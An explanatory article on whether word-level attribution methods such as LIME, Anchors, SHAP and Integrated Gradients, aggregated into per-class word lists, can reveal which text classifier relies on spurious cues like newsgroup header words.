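# Can word-level explanations of text classifiers show which one relies on spurious cues?

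## Text classifiers, spurious cues and scores for single words

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and not spam, or positive and negative reviews. Developers train it on some of the texts whose classes they already know, then report the share of the remaining, held-out texts that it classifies correctly. The held-out texts nearly always come from the same source as the training texts, so relying on a quirk of that source raises accuracy on both but may not help on texts from elsewhere.

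Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe a classifier that sorts posts from two online discussion groups, one on atheism and one on Christianity. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the words ranked most important for one of its predictions included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", all from the posts' headers. "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those posts are from the atheism group.

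A second classifier could be equally accurate on held-out posts but have learned from the body of the posts instead. Held-out accuracy cannot distinguish the two. Ribeiro and colleagues created this situation by adding ten artificial words to product reviews. In the training and validation reviews, each word appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other; in the test reviews, it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained classifiers repeatedly until they had pairs whose accuracy was within 0.1% on validation data but differed by at least 5% on test data, so validation accuracy was no help in choosing the better of the two.

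Lists of the words that drive each classifier might show which one relies on spurious cues, with "Posting" near the top of one list and missing from the other. Whether they do depends on much that the lists leave out, including the type of classifier that produced each one.

### The classifiers

The simplest kind of text classifier is a linear model on word counts. It ignores word order and counts how often each word in the vocabulary occurs. Training assigns each word a coefficient, and the classifier multiplies each count by its coefficient and adds up the results. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) uses logistic regression, which converts the sum $\langle x,\theta\rangle$ into a probability with the function $1/(1+e^{-\langle x,\theta\rangle})$. Many developers replace the raw counts with TF-IDF values, which give more weight to words that few texts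 contain. The atheism classifier above was a related model, a support vector machine with a curved boundary between the classes, and it has no single coefficient per word.

A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions ("does *god* occur?") in which each answer determines the next question. A tree ensemble combines many trees. The random forest, the most common type, trains each tree on a different random part of the data and averages their outputs. A word's effect on a forest's output depends on which other words are present. Forests can be less accurate than linear models on text. In *Classification of text documents using sparse features*, a worked example from the widely used machine-learning library scikit-learn, a random forest reached an accuracy of 0.70 on posts from four newsgroups, while four linear models reached 0.75 to 0.77.

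Fine-tuned transformers are neural networks trained first to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large body of text, and then on labelled examples. Most of the older studies use one called BERT. A transformer turns each word or word fragment into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts each vector according to the others, so "bad" after "not" gets a different representation from "bad" on its own. The network has hundreds of millions of parameters, and none of them is the coefficient of a word.

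### Association, reliance and harm

A spurious cue is a feature that predicts the class in the training data, but that we have no reason to expect to predict it where the classifier will be used. Whether a cue is spurious therefore depends on the use. "Posting" would still help someone identify posts about atheism in the rest of the same archive, but it would not help classify a web page. *The 20 newsgroups text dataset*, scikit-learn's documentation for the collection these posts come from, warns that classifiers easily overfit the headers and that their high scores would not carry over to documents from another period.

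Other definitions don't consider whether the classifier uses the feature. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, requires only that the attribute not predict the label. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, measure spuriousness on a scale. For texts that lack both the feature and the label, they consider the probability that adding the feature would produce the label. The feature's spuriousness is one minus that probability. By this measure almost every word is spurious to some degree, since context can override almost any word's effect on the label, and they concede that the measure may be too strict.

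A classifier relies on a cue if changing the cue, with the rest of the text held fixed, materially changes its predictions. Write $f_c(x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$ on text $x$, and let $x^{*}$ be the same text with only the cue altered. Reliance is measured by the size of $f_c(x)-f_c(x^{*})$ over the texts that contain the cue, and the tester has to choose beforehand how large a difference counts as material. The tester also has to decide whether to delete the cue or replace it. Joshi and colleagues propose having a language model fill the gap with another word that fits, so that "Titanic" might become "Ip Man". The cue may have to be a group of words, since Ribeiro and colleagues note that changing one feature at a time often doesn't change a decision tree's prediction. Tested that way, a classifier that uses several interchangeable header words would seem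 to rely on none of them.

*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) calls such a check an invariance test when the altered property should not affect the true class. Its counterpart, the sensitivity test, makes the smallest edit that should change the true class and checks that the prediction changes too.

Even when a word is associated with a class, the classifier may not use it, and a classifier that does use it isn't necessarily broken.

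A word can be strongly associated with a class without influencing the classifier. Before training, the scikit-learn example discards every word that occurs in fewer than five training posts, so a word that occurs in only four posts, all of them about atheism, cannot affect any prediction.

A word's association with a label also doesn't establish whether changing the word would change the label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows this with a toy grammar of restaurant reviews in which pizza tends to get praise and sushi tends to get complaints. The share of pizza reviews that are positive is $(1+\alpha)/2$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the tendency, so it is 80% when $\alpha$ is 0.6. Yet swapping "sushi" for "pizza" in any given sentence doesn't change its sentiment. Words can also affect sentiment without being associated with it. Suppose that half of the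 positive reviews have the form "is delicious" and half "isn't disappointing", while the negative ones are split equally between "is disappointing" and "isn't delicious". Then "is", "isn't", "delicious" and "disappointing" each occur equally often in both classes, so none is associated with sentiment on its own, but a classifier has to use them all to get these reviews right. Searching the training data for suspicious associations would therefore find "pizza" but miss "isn't".

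Classifiers also often rely on a word without harm, and negation is the standard example. Joshi and colleagues take a case from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither. "The differential will not grow" contradicts "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Without "not", nobody can tell what the label should be, so a good classifier, like a person, changes its answer when the word is removed. Relying on "not" becomes harmful when the classifier predicts a contradiction, or a negative review, whenever the word is present, regardless of the rest of the text. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses the same criterion for images: a feature is harmful if it is enough by itself to trigger the class, as when a classifier reports a hummingbird in a picture of an empty bird feeder.

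*Automated Trustworthiness Oracle Generation for Machine Learning Text Classifiers* (Tung, Cho and colleagues, 2024) describes a BERT-based classifier of Amazon reviews that made errors because it relied on spurious cues. It correctly labelled a complaint as negative, with high confidence, but the words with the highest scores included "back", "the", "anything" and "through". When Tung and colleagues deleted some of these words, the prediction flipped to positive, although "too slow" and "give up" remained. When they inserted "back", "through" and "anything" into a favourable review without altering its meaning, the classifier switched from a confident positive to negative. These examples were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they show that it happens in a fine-tuned transformer but not how often.

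### Scoring one word in one text

A local explanation gives each word in one text an attribution score, which measures how much the word contributed to the prediction for that text. A global explanation describes the classifier's behaviour over many texts. One example is a class word list, which ranks the words that most drive a classifier towards one class. Neither kind of explanation guarantees the other because, as Ribeiro and colleagues point out, a word can matter a great deal in one text and little overall, or the other way round.

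Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the classifier actually does, while plausibility is whether the explanation makes sense to a person. An explanation with "Posting" at the top is an implausible account of why a post is about atheism, but it may still be faithful.

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) is the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016. It needs no access to the inside of the classifier, only the ability to run it many times. Mardaoui and Garreau (2020), in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*, set out what the default code does with a text of $d$ distinct words:

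1. Draw a number $s$ at random between 1 and $d$, pick $s$ of the words at random, and delete every occurrence of them. Repeat 5,000 times.
2. Run the classifier on each shortened text and record its probability $y_i$ for the class in question.
3. Weight each shortened text by its closeness to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts $y_i$ from $z_i$, a row of ones and zeros recording which words survived.

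The weight in the third step depends only on the share of distinct words that the deletion removed:

$$\pi_i=\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-s/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

Here $\nu$, the bandwidth, sets how quickly the weight falls off. At the default of 0.25, a sample that has lost a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one that has lost half gets 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths gets 0.02. The fit then minimises a weighted squared error plus a penalty on large coefficients:

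$$\hat\beta=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i\,(y_i-\beta^{\top}z_i)^2+\lambda\lVert\beta\rVert^2$$

The entry $\hat\beta_j$ is the attribution score of word $j$. With 5,000 samples and a few dozen words, the penalty has little effect. Ribeiro and colleagues' original formulation uses the same weighted squared error, but it limits the explanation to $K$ words instead of using a penalty. A procedure called Lasso selects the $K$ words, and ordinary least squares then sets their scores.

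A word's score estimates how much deleting the word would lower the classifier's output. In *LIME* (2016), a post introducing the method, a random forest gives a newsgroup message a probability of 0.57 for atheism, and the words "Host" and "NNTP" (another header word) have scores of 0.14 and 0.12. Deleting both should lower the probability to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result is close to that. More generally, Mardaoui and Garreau show that when all samples carry nearly equal weight, a word's score is, up to a constant, the classifier's average output on the samples that keep the word, minus the typical value of that average for the other words.

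There is decent evidence that LIME works on small classifiers. Mardaoui and Garreau prove that if a classifier only checks whether one given word is present, LIME gives that word a score of one and all others zero. Ribeiro and colleagues trained logistic regressions and decision trees that use at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words the explanation should contain. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. With a transformer, we don't know in advance which words the explanation should contain.

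LIME's scores can depend on the bandwidth $\nu$, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. In one of their runs, the word "came" had a negative score at $\nu\approx0.1$ and a positive one above 0.2, for the same text and classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a linear fit may also describe a classifier poorly if the classifier is highly nonlinear near the text being explained. Researchers have since produced many variants of LIME, but the 2025 review *Which LIME should I trust?* still describes stability and robustness as problems that need work.

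Anchors is a later method from the same three researchers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a rule: a set of words such that, while they stay in the text and the other words change at random, the prediction stays the same with a probability of at least 0.95. For "This movie is not bad" the anchor is "not" together with "bad". Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, turn this into a score for a single word, namely the probability that the prediction holds while that word is kept:

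$$\Pr\left[f(x)=f(d)\mid w\text{ stays at position }i\right]$$

Here $d$ is the document and $x$ a random alteration of it. The score depends heavily on how the words are altered. The 2018 paper swaps in words of the same part of speech and similar meaning. According to *A Sea of Words* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2022), the default code replaces each word outside the anchor with a placeholder with probability one half. Mor and colleagues use a small transformer to suggest substitutes. The one-word score measures how often the prediction holds when a word is kept, not how much keeping that word changes the result. If a prediction survives nearly any alteration, every word scores close to one, even "the". Lopardo and colleagues prove that an exhaustive search for the shortest rule leaves out words that the classifier ignores, but this guarantee does not apply to the one-word score.

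Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, apply them to predictions under the name SHAP. Let $N$ be the set of words in the text and $v(S)$ the classifier's output when only the words in $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is its average effect on joining, over all the orders in which the words could arrive:

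$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

A classifier might give the text "not bad" a 0.9 probability of being a positive review, but give 0.3 to "not" alone, 0.1 to "bad" alone and 0.5 to an empty text. Adding "not" first lowers the probability by 0.2, and adding it second raises it by 0.8, so its score is the average, 0.3. "Bad" likewise scores 0.1. The scores add up to 0.4, exactly the difference between the probabilities for the empty text and the full one. Lundberg and Lee prove that no other additive scheme has this property while also giving absent words zero and never lowering a word's score when the classifier changes so that the word has at least as large an effect in every context. They also show that LIME's own weights do not yield Shapley values, but that a LIME-style regression does with a particular formula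 for the weights.

That theorem leaves $v$ open. *The Explanation Game* (2019) mentions the empty string as a natural starting point for sentiment classification. When $S$ contains only some of the words, one can fill in the missing words from a reference distribution, or average over texts that contain the words in $S$. In their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) note that the two choices agree only when the features are independent of each other. Header words are not independent. For example, "NNTP", "Posting" and "Host" all come from the header line "NNTP-Posting-Host". With the second choice, a word that the classifier ignores can get credit simply because it nearly always appears with a word that the classifier uses.

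Integrated Gradients works on neural networks, because it needs the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each input number changes. The gradient at the text itself can mislead. When a classifier is already 99% sure, its output is almost flat, and every word looks unimportant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) therefore starts from a baseline input $x'$, moves in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and adds up the gradients along the way:

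$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores sum to $f(x)-f(x')$. For text, the paper suggests an embedding of all zeros as the baseline $x'$. A word's score is the sum of the scores for the entries of its embedding. Two networks that compute the same function always get the same scores, even if their internal structure differs. The method is no use on a random forest, because the forest's output changes in steps and its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere.

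A linear model provides its own word scores. Word $j$ contributes its coefficient times its value in the text, $w_jx_j$, to the model's sum. Calculating this contribution requires no sampling, approximation or choice of baseline. The score is exact for the sum but not for the probability, because the logistic function flattens at both ends, so the same contribution changes an uncertain prediction much more than a confident one. A model with exact scores can still be hard to read. The scikit-learn model trained on posts with their headers included has 7,831 words, each with a coefficient for each of the four newsgroups.

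Because the right answer is known there, the linear model is also a good place to compare the methods.

| Method | Score of word $j$ in a linear model |
|---|---|
| The model's own coefficients | $w_jx_j$ |
| LIME | about $1.36\,w_jx_j$, for TF-IDF values and nearly equal sample weights (Mardaoui and Garreau) |
| Shapley values | $w_j(x_j-\text{average }x_j)$, if words are independent (Lundberg and Lee) |
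| Integrated Gradients | $w_j(x_j-x'_j)$, which is $w_jx_j$ for a baseline of zero |
| Anchors | no number for each word; the rule takes the words with the largest positive $w_j$ times a rarity factor (Lopardo and colleagues) |

The rankings can differ even here. A common word that is missing from a text scores zero by the model's own coefficients, but its Shapley value, with the whole vocabulary as features, is $-w_j$ times the word's average feature value.

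### From a word on a list to a spurious cue

Each of these methods yields numbers for one text, and the verdict that people want is about a classifier. Getting from one to the other takes an argument with four premises:

1. The attribution scores are faithful: words with high scores are words on which the classifier relies, and words with low scores are not.
2. Aggregation, the rule that combines attribution scores from many texts into one score per word and class, keeps the cue visible.
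3. Lists from different classifiers are comparable, so that a difference between two lists reflects a difference in reliance.
4. The reader recognises the cue as spurious.

If all four conditions hold, and "Posting" ranks high on the first classifier's list but does not appear on the second's, then only the first classifier relies on a spurious cue.

An explanation can be unfaithful by omitting a cue that the classifier relies on (a miss) or by showing one that it does not rely on (a false alarm). Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues that gives some reason to worry about explanations whatever the cue. Across six attribution methods and four tasks, the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey also distinguish an attribution score, which divides up a prediction relative to some reference, from a causal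 effect, which is what happens to the prediction when somebody changes the feature. Most methods produce attribution scores, whereas reliance as defined above is a causal effect.

The aggregation premise matters because the rule for combining a word's scores across texts affects which words rank highest. Mor and colleagues observe that summing the scores favours words that are merely frequent, since small errors accumulate, while averaging favours words that occur once or twice. A header word found in a fifth of all posts and the surname of one prolific poster would rank very differently under the two rules.

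The assumption people state least often is that the scores are comparable. A LIME score is in units of probability, while a coefficient's units depend on the term weighting and the training procedure, so the same word can rank differently for reasons unrelated to reliance. The absence of "Posting" from the second classifier's top ten is also weak evidence that it doesn't rely on spurious cues if it spreads its reliance over thirty header words, none of which ranks in the top ten.

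A reader can easily recognise "Posting" as a spurious cue, but other words are harder to judge. In the scikit-learn example, the top five words for atheism include "keith" and "caltech", which make sense only after one reads the posts and finds quoted messages from a Keith Allan Schneider with a Caltech e-mail address. After scikit-learn's filter has removed headers, signatures and quotations, the top five are "don", "people", "say", "religion" and "post". The list alone doesn't show whether "post" is left over from the metadata or is a word people use when they argue online. Tung and colleagues try to automate the judgement by measuring how closely a word's meaning relates to the name of the class. They have to allow for indirect links, such as "extension", which relates to "computer" through "file". Relatedness would still not identify "not" as a legitimate cue, because it belongs to no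 topic, although a classifier needs it. Eisenstein argues that spuriousness cannot be meaningfully defined without knowledge of the domain, and a ranked list of words does not contain that knowledge.

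## How scores from many texts become a word list for each class

Explaining $n$ texts one at a time produces a table with a row for each text and a column for each word in the vocabulary. The entry $W_{ij}$ is the attribution score of word $j$ in text $i$, or zero if the word doesn't occur there. An aggregation rule then turns each column into one score per class, and sorting the words by that score gives the word list for each class.

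### Adding, averaging and weighting by class

Ribeiro and colleagues devised the rule that later work takes as its starting point, though they weren't trying to make lists. They wanted to show people a few explained texts that together cover the words that matter. They give word $j$ the importance

$$I_j=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}|W_{ij}|}$$

and choose a set $V$ of at most $B$ texts with a procedure called submodular pick. It tries to maximise the coverage

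$$c(V,W,I)=\sum_{j}\mathbb{1}\left[\exists\, i\in V: W_{ij}>0\right]\,I_j,$$

with the entries of $W$ taken as absolute values. The coverage is the total importance of the words that appear in at least one chosen explanation. A word counts once however many of the chosen texts contain it, so a second text with the same words adds nothing. Finding the best set is NP-hard, and the procedure is therefore greedy: it starts with no texts and repeatedly adds the one that raises coverage most. This guarantees at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

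*Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models* (van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas, 2019) considers $I_j$ apart from this procedure and examines whether it ranks words by their effect on the classifier. The paper identifies two assumptions behind $I_j$. The first is that a higher score means a larger effect, even when the scores come from different texts. This is doubtful because the size of a LIME score depends on how many words the explanation includes and on the probability it has to account for. The second is that words that occur more often matter more, which would put "the" and "and" near the top of any list.

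Their first alternative is the average score over the texts where the word has one:

$$I^{\text{avg}}_j=\frac{\sum_i|W_{ij}|}{\left|\{i:W_{ij}\neq0\}\right|}$$

With averaging, a word no longer ranks higher just because it is frequent, but the average is informative only if the word has a similar effect wherever it occurs. For example, averaging "host" in header lines with "host" in discussions of communion could hide a large effect in headers.

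The second alternative keeps the summed score and lowers it for words whose scores are spread over several classes. Let $S_c$ be the texts that the classifier assigns to class $c$. The share of word $j$'s importance that belongs to class $c$ is

$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_c}|W_{ij}|}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in S_{c'}}|W_{ij}|}}$$

and the Shannon entropy $H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj}$ measures how evenly these shares are spread. It is zero when one class has everything and largest when all classes have the same share. The entropy-weighted importance is then

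$$I^{H}_j=\left(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\right)I_j$$

where $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest entropies of any word.

Van der Linden and colleagues build the list for class $c$ by adding up scores over only the texts in $S_c$. They use absolute values, so a word that lowers the probability of $c$ in those texts moves up the list just as a word that raises it would. "Bad" could therefore rank high for positive reviews because of the reviews that the classifier called positive despite that word.

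An invented example shows how much the rules can differ. It has 1,000 newsgroup posts, half assigned to atheism and half to Christianity. The word "the" scores 0.01 in every post. "Posting" scores 0.2 in 220 posts, 218 of them in the atheism class, and "keith" scores 0.9 in one post.

| Word | Posts | Score in each | Square root of sum | Average | Entropy-weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1,000 | 0.01 | 3.16 | 0.01 | 0 |
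| posting | 220 | 0.2 | 6.63 | 0.20 | 3.80 |
| keith | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

The summed rule puts "posting" first and "the" second, and the average rule puts "keith" first. Taking the square root keeps the words in the same order but shrinks the gaps between their scores, which affects the texts that submodular pick selects. It also has an odd effect on the entropy. The Christianity class contributes less than 1% of the total score of "posting", but its share rises to 9% after the square roots, and "posting" loses 43% of its importance.

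"Posting" does well in this table, but other words could easily push it off a list of ten. Many words in a newsgroup collection occur only once. If 200 of them score above 0.2, the average rule ranks "posting" 201st at best. The summed rule instead favors frequent words. If a hundred function words each score 0.05 in all 1,000 posts, each has a sum of 50, so "posting", with a sum of 44, ranks below all of them even though it changes predictions by 0.2. Neither case changes the classifier or the local explanations of "posting".

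A minimum count is the usual remedy for rare words. Requiring five occurrences would remove "keith" and the 200 other words that occur only once, and "posting" would return to the top of the average list. But the filter would also remove fifty surnames that occur in four posts each, even though together they are a cue in up to 200 posts.

### A rule for noisy anchors

Mor and colleagues aggregate Anchors explanations. They count an occurrence of a word as an anchor if its one-word score in that text reaches a threshold, so the values they combine are binary. $A^+(w,c)$ is the number of times word $w$ is an anchor in texts assigned to class $c$, and $A^-(w,c)$ is the number of times it occurs there without being one. The summed rule becomes $\sqrt{A^+}$, and the average rule becomes $A^+/(A^++A^-)$.

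To keep mistaken anchors from favouring frequent words, Mor and colleagues use a simple model of how the texts arise. Where the algorithm found an anchor, the word comes from a distribution $q$ of words that really drive the class with probability $\alpha$, and from a background distribution $p$ otherwise. Everywhere else the word comes from $p$. The distributions that make the observed texts most probable give each word the score

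$$\tilde q(w,c)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{A^+(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^+(w',c)}-\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}-1\right)\frac{A^-(w,c)}{\sum_{w'}A^-(w',c)}$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which amounts to assuming that half of the anchors are wrong. The score is then twice the word's share of all anchors minus its share of all non-anchors.

Suppose a class has 1,000 anchors and 20,000 non-anchors in all. "The" is an anchor in 20 of its 1,000 occurrences, "posting" in 150 of 220, and "keith" in its only one. Counting anchors ranks "the" well above "keith", by 20 to 1. The probabilistic rule gives "posting" about 0.30, "keith" 0.002 and "the" −0.009, so "the" drops to last place. (A smoothing step then makes all the scores positive without changing their order.)

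In their experiments, the rules produced very different lists from the same anchors. For a classifier that separates spam from genuine toy reviews, the lists for genuine reviews began as follows.

| Rule | Highest-ranked words for genuine toy reviews |
|---|---|
| Summed | not, but, it, the, disappointment, to |
| Average | narrower, tipping, expanding, mouths, stains, tone |
| Probabilistic | not, but, disappointment, broke, small, it |

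The average list consists of rare words and looks arbitrary. The probabilistic list is the easiest to read, but not necessarily the best for finding spurious cues. In the data on tweets about the coronavirus, the summed rule ranked "co" 11th and "corona" 15th for positive tweets, while the probabilistic rule ranked both around 750th. "Co" is probably left over from the shortened web addresses that Twitter puts into tweets. The lists can't show whether the classifier relies on "co" or whether it is an anchor only by chance. If it is there by chance, the probabilistic list is right to rank it low, but otherwise a reader of that list would miss a cue they would want to know about.

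Filtering the candidate words changes the lists too. Mor and colleagues also drop stop words (very common words such as "the" and "but") because, they argue, these words reveal little about the model. With that filter, the list for genuine toy reviews starts with "small", "broke" and "disappointed", and no longer includes "not". If a classifier labelled every review containing "not" as genuine, its filtered list would look entirely reasonable.

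The shortcuts are there because aggregation is slow. Processing 10,000 documents took almost two days with the published Anchors code, and still took more than an hour after Mor and colleagues optimised it. They made the code up to 30 times faster by, among other things, drawing fewer random alterations of each text and requiring less certainty about each anchor. The fast and slow versions generally share around 80% of their top 20 words, so about four words on the list depend on settings unrelated to the classifier. By the measure described next, the faster version's lists were mostly no worse.

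### Measuring a list by deleting its words

If a list ranks words by their effect on the classifier, deleting the top-ranked words should change predictions more than deleting others. Van der Linden and colleagues turn this into a number by adapting the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), an existing measure for single explanations. They rank the words of each text by the global list, delete them one after another from the top, and record the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted:

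$$\mathrm{AOPC}_{\text{global}}=\frac{1}{K+1}\left\langle\sum_{k=0}^{K}f(x^{(0)})-f(x^{(k)})\right\rangle$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the text without its $k$ highest-ranked words, and the angle brackets stand for the average over all test texts. If the probability for a text falls from 0.9 to 0.6 with the first deletion and to 0.5 with the second, the text contributes $(0+0.3+0.4)/3$, or about 0.23, at $K=2$. For a good list, the curve of the measure against $K$ is high and rises steeply at the start.

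They tested the three rules on two neural networks, using LIME explanations. One was a recurrent network that classified the sentiment of sentences from film, product and restaurant reviews with an accuracy of 0.85. The other was a convolutional network that sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups collection into all twenty groups with an accuracy of about 0.75. They deleted up to 20 words from each sentence and up to 50 from each post.

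On both tasks, the summed rule did only slightly better than deleting words at random. Its curve started no more steeply than the random one, so the words it ranked highest had no more effect than the average word. The curves for the other two rules were higher and rose much faster. The average rule did slightly better on sentiment, and the entropy-weighted rule did slightly better on the newsgroups. Van der Linden and colleagues suspect that, on the newsgroups, words important to one group got low averages because they scored low in the other nineteen.

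The lists for individual newsgroups fit these results. Under the summed rule, the top ten words for several groups included the same common words and punctuation marks. The average rule removed those but gave clearly distinct lists for only a minority of the groups, while the entropy-weighted rule gave clearly distinct lists for most.

Mor and colleagues got nearly the opposite ranking. They compared the rules on two sets of tweets and two sets of Amazon reviews, using logistic regression, BERT and a later transformer called DeBERTa. The average rule did worst with all three classifiers. The summed and entropy-weighted rules performed about as well as the probabilistic one. Mor and colleagues still prefer the probabilistic lists because they find them more useful to read. Adding a short sentence with one of the listed words to texts of another class sharply lowered accuracy.

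The most likely reason for the disagreement is that the two teams measured different things. Van der Linden and colleagues delete each text's own $K$ highest-ranked words. Mor and colleagues delete only the words in the overall top $k$, so a text that contains none of them stays unchanged. A rare word therefore has almost no effect on their measure, even if it decides the prediction in the one text that contains it.

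For the three invented words, suppose that deleting a word lowers the probability by exactly its score, that the post with "keith" doesn't contain "posting", and that we delete one word. The summed and average rules are then almost tied by the 2019 method but differ by a factor of about 50 by the method of Mor and colleagues. By the 2019 method, the summed rule removes "posting" from 220 posts and "the" from the other 780, for an average drop of 0.052. The average rule removes "keith" from one post, "posting" from 220 and "the" from the rest, for an average drop of 0.053. By the method of Mor and colleagues, the summed rule removes only "posting", for an average drop of 0.044, and the average rule removes only "keith", for an average drop of 0.0009.

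The local explanations also differ. LIME can give every function word a small score in every text, and these scores add up, whereas Anchors gives most of them no score. Mor and colleagues also found that a word is usually an anchor for at most one class. Most words then have very low entropy, so the entropy-weighted rule has little to correct. Text length could also matter, because Mor and colleagues used only texts of up to 200 characters. Neither team reports both measures for the same lists, so we don't know how much each difference contributes.

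The best measure for finding spurious cues depends on the kind of cue. A list of twenty words that scores well with Mor and colleagues' method contains words that affect many texts, such as "posting". The 2019 method is a better test of whether a ranking of the whole vocabulary places the decisive words in each text above its other words, even when they are names that occur in few posts. But nobody reads a ranking of the whole vocabulary, so the 2019 result is weaker evidence for the average rule than it looks.

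Neither measure can show which of two classifiers has the more faithful list. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) explains why, using two linear models of four features. The first has coefficients 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1 when all four features are present, and we know the exact contribution of each feature. Deleting features in the correct order gives an AOPC of 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second scores higher only because it relies mostly on one feature.

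The differences are larger among real transformers. On short restaurant reviews, the highest AOPC any word ordering could reach was around 0.3 for one model and around 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to perfect for the first but poor for the second. Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and text. On a set of news articles, rescaling greatly changed the ranking of the models (a rank correlation of 0.25 with the old ranking) but hardly changed the ranking of the explanation methods within each model (0.90). They studied explanations of single texts, but AOPC for whole lists averages the same kind of drop and should have the same problem. Comparing aggregation rules on one classifier, as van der Linden and Mor and their colleagues did, is therefore much safer than comparing the curves of two classifiers.

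### Content words and stop words

Political scientists who use text classifiers want word lists that are about politics. In *Class Explanations*, Saynova, Bruinsma and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on speeches from the Swedish parliament between 1993 and 2018 to tell whether the speaker was a Social Democrat or a Moderate (the main party of the centre-right). They first deleted most references to politicians and parties, because these would have made the task trivial. Two human annotators then got only 58% and 56% of 100 speeches right. Logistic regression on single words was 76.9% accurate, and a Swedish BERT model was 78.4% accurate. Adding two- and three-word phrases to the logistic regression did not help, so most of the usable signal seems to lie in single words.

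They make the class word lists in four steps:

1. Explain 2,000 held-out speeches with LIME, and keep the ten most important words from each speech that the classifier got right.
2. Divide these words into two sets, according to whether their score counts towards one party or the other.
3. Sort each set, and drop words that occur in only one or two speeches.
4. Print the words around each occurrence of the top-ranked words, so that a reader can see how speakers use them.

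The second step avoids the problem with absolute values, and a word can end up on both lists. "Budgetpropositionen" (the budget bill) did, presumably because the parties mention it in different contexts. The first step has a drawback for anyone looking for spurious cues, since it leaves out the speeches where a cue led the classifier to the wrong answer. Saynova and colleagues note that one can run the procedure on the misclassified speeches instead.

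They sort in two ways. One is a version of the average rule,

$$h_j=\frac{1}{m_j}\sum_{i=1}^{N}W_{ij}$$

where $m_j$ is the number of times word $j$ occurs in all the explained speeches. The average rule of 2019 divides by the number of texts in which the word has a score. This one divides by all its occurrences, including those in speeches where it did not make the top ten, and common words sink much further as a result. The other way ignores the LIME scores once the sets are complete. It takes an embedding of each word from a model trained on general Swedish text, and sorts the words along the direction in which the embeddings vary most, known as the first principal component. That direction happened to run from specialised political terms to everyday words.

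Both methods separated the two kinds of word. Sorted by average score, the Moderates' list begins with the Swedish for "left-wing government", "poverty alleviation" and "benefits dependency", and ends with "as" and two forms of "one". Submodular pick did worse on the same classifier. The explanation for the first speech it selected was full of words like "is", "as" and "we", as expected when importance is summed.

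The Social Democrats' list also includes two references to other parties that the researchers' clean-up had missed. The second word, "moderatledda", means "Moderate-led", and the third, "kd", is the abbreviation of the Christian Democrats. A developer who read this list would know to delete these words before training again.

Moving stop words to the bottom of the list is harder to justify if the aim is to find out what the classifier relies on. The logistic regression's coefficients don't come from LIME, yet the words with the strongest ones include "det" (it), "också" (also) and "synnerhet" (in particular) alongside "sjuka" (sick) and "arbetslösa" (unemployed). Stop words in the explanations of BERT are therefore not necessarily noise from LIME. Saynova and colleagues suspect that these speech habits are the less robust part of what the models learn, since a few frequent speakers could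 account for them. If that's right, the sorting puts the words most likely to be spurious at the bottom of the list, where readers are unlikely to look.

Some indirect evidence supports the suspicion. In 211 of the 2,000 held-out speeches, the words in the explanation leaned towards the political end of the scale. BERT classified 88% of these speeches correctly, compared with 79% of the others. This is only a correlation, and speeches full of policy terms may simply be easier to classify. Saynova and colleagues did not check whether deleting the listed words changes the predictions, and they left faithfulness to future work.

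### Clusters and other alternatives to one list

A single list per class also discards the information about which words occur together, whatever the aggregation rule. Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, instead keep the table's separate row for each text. In each row they keep the scores of the five highest-scoring words or word fragments, set all other entries to zero and scale the row to length one. They then use $k$-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group texts with similar rows. They score each word by the size of the gradient at its embedding, which earlier work had found to be the most faithful method for cues of this kind in BERT.

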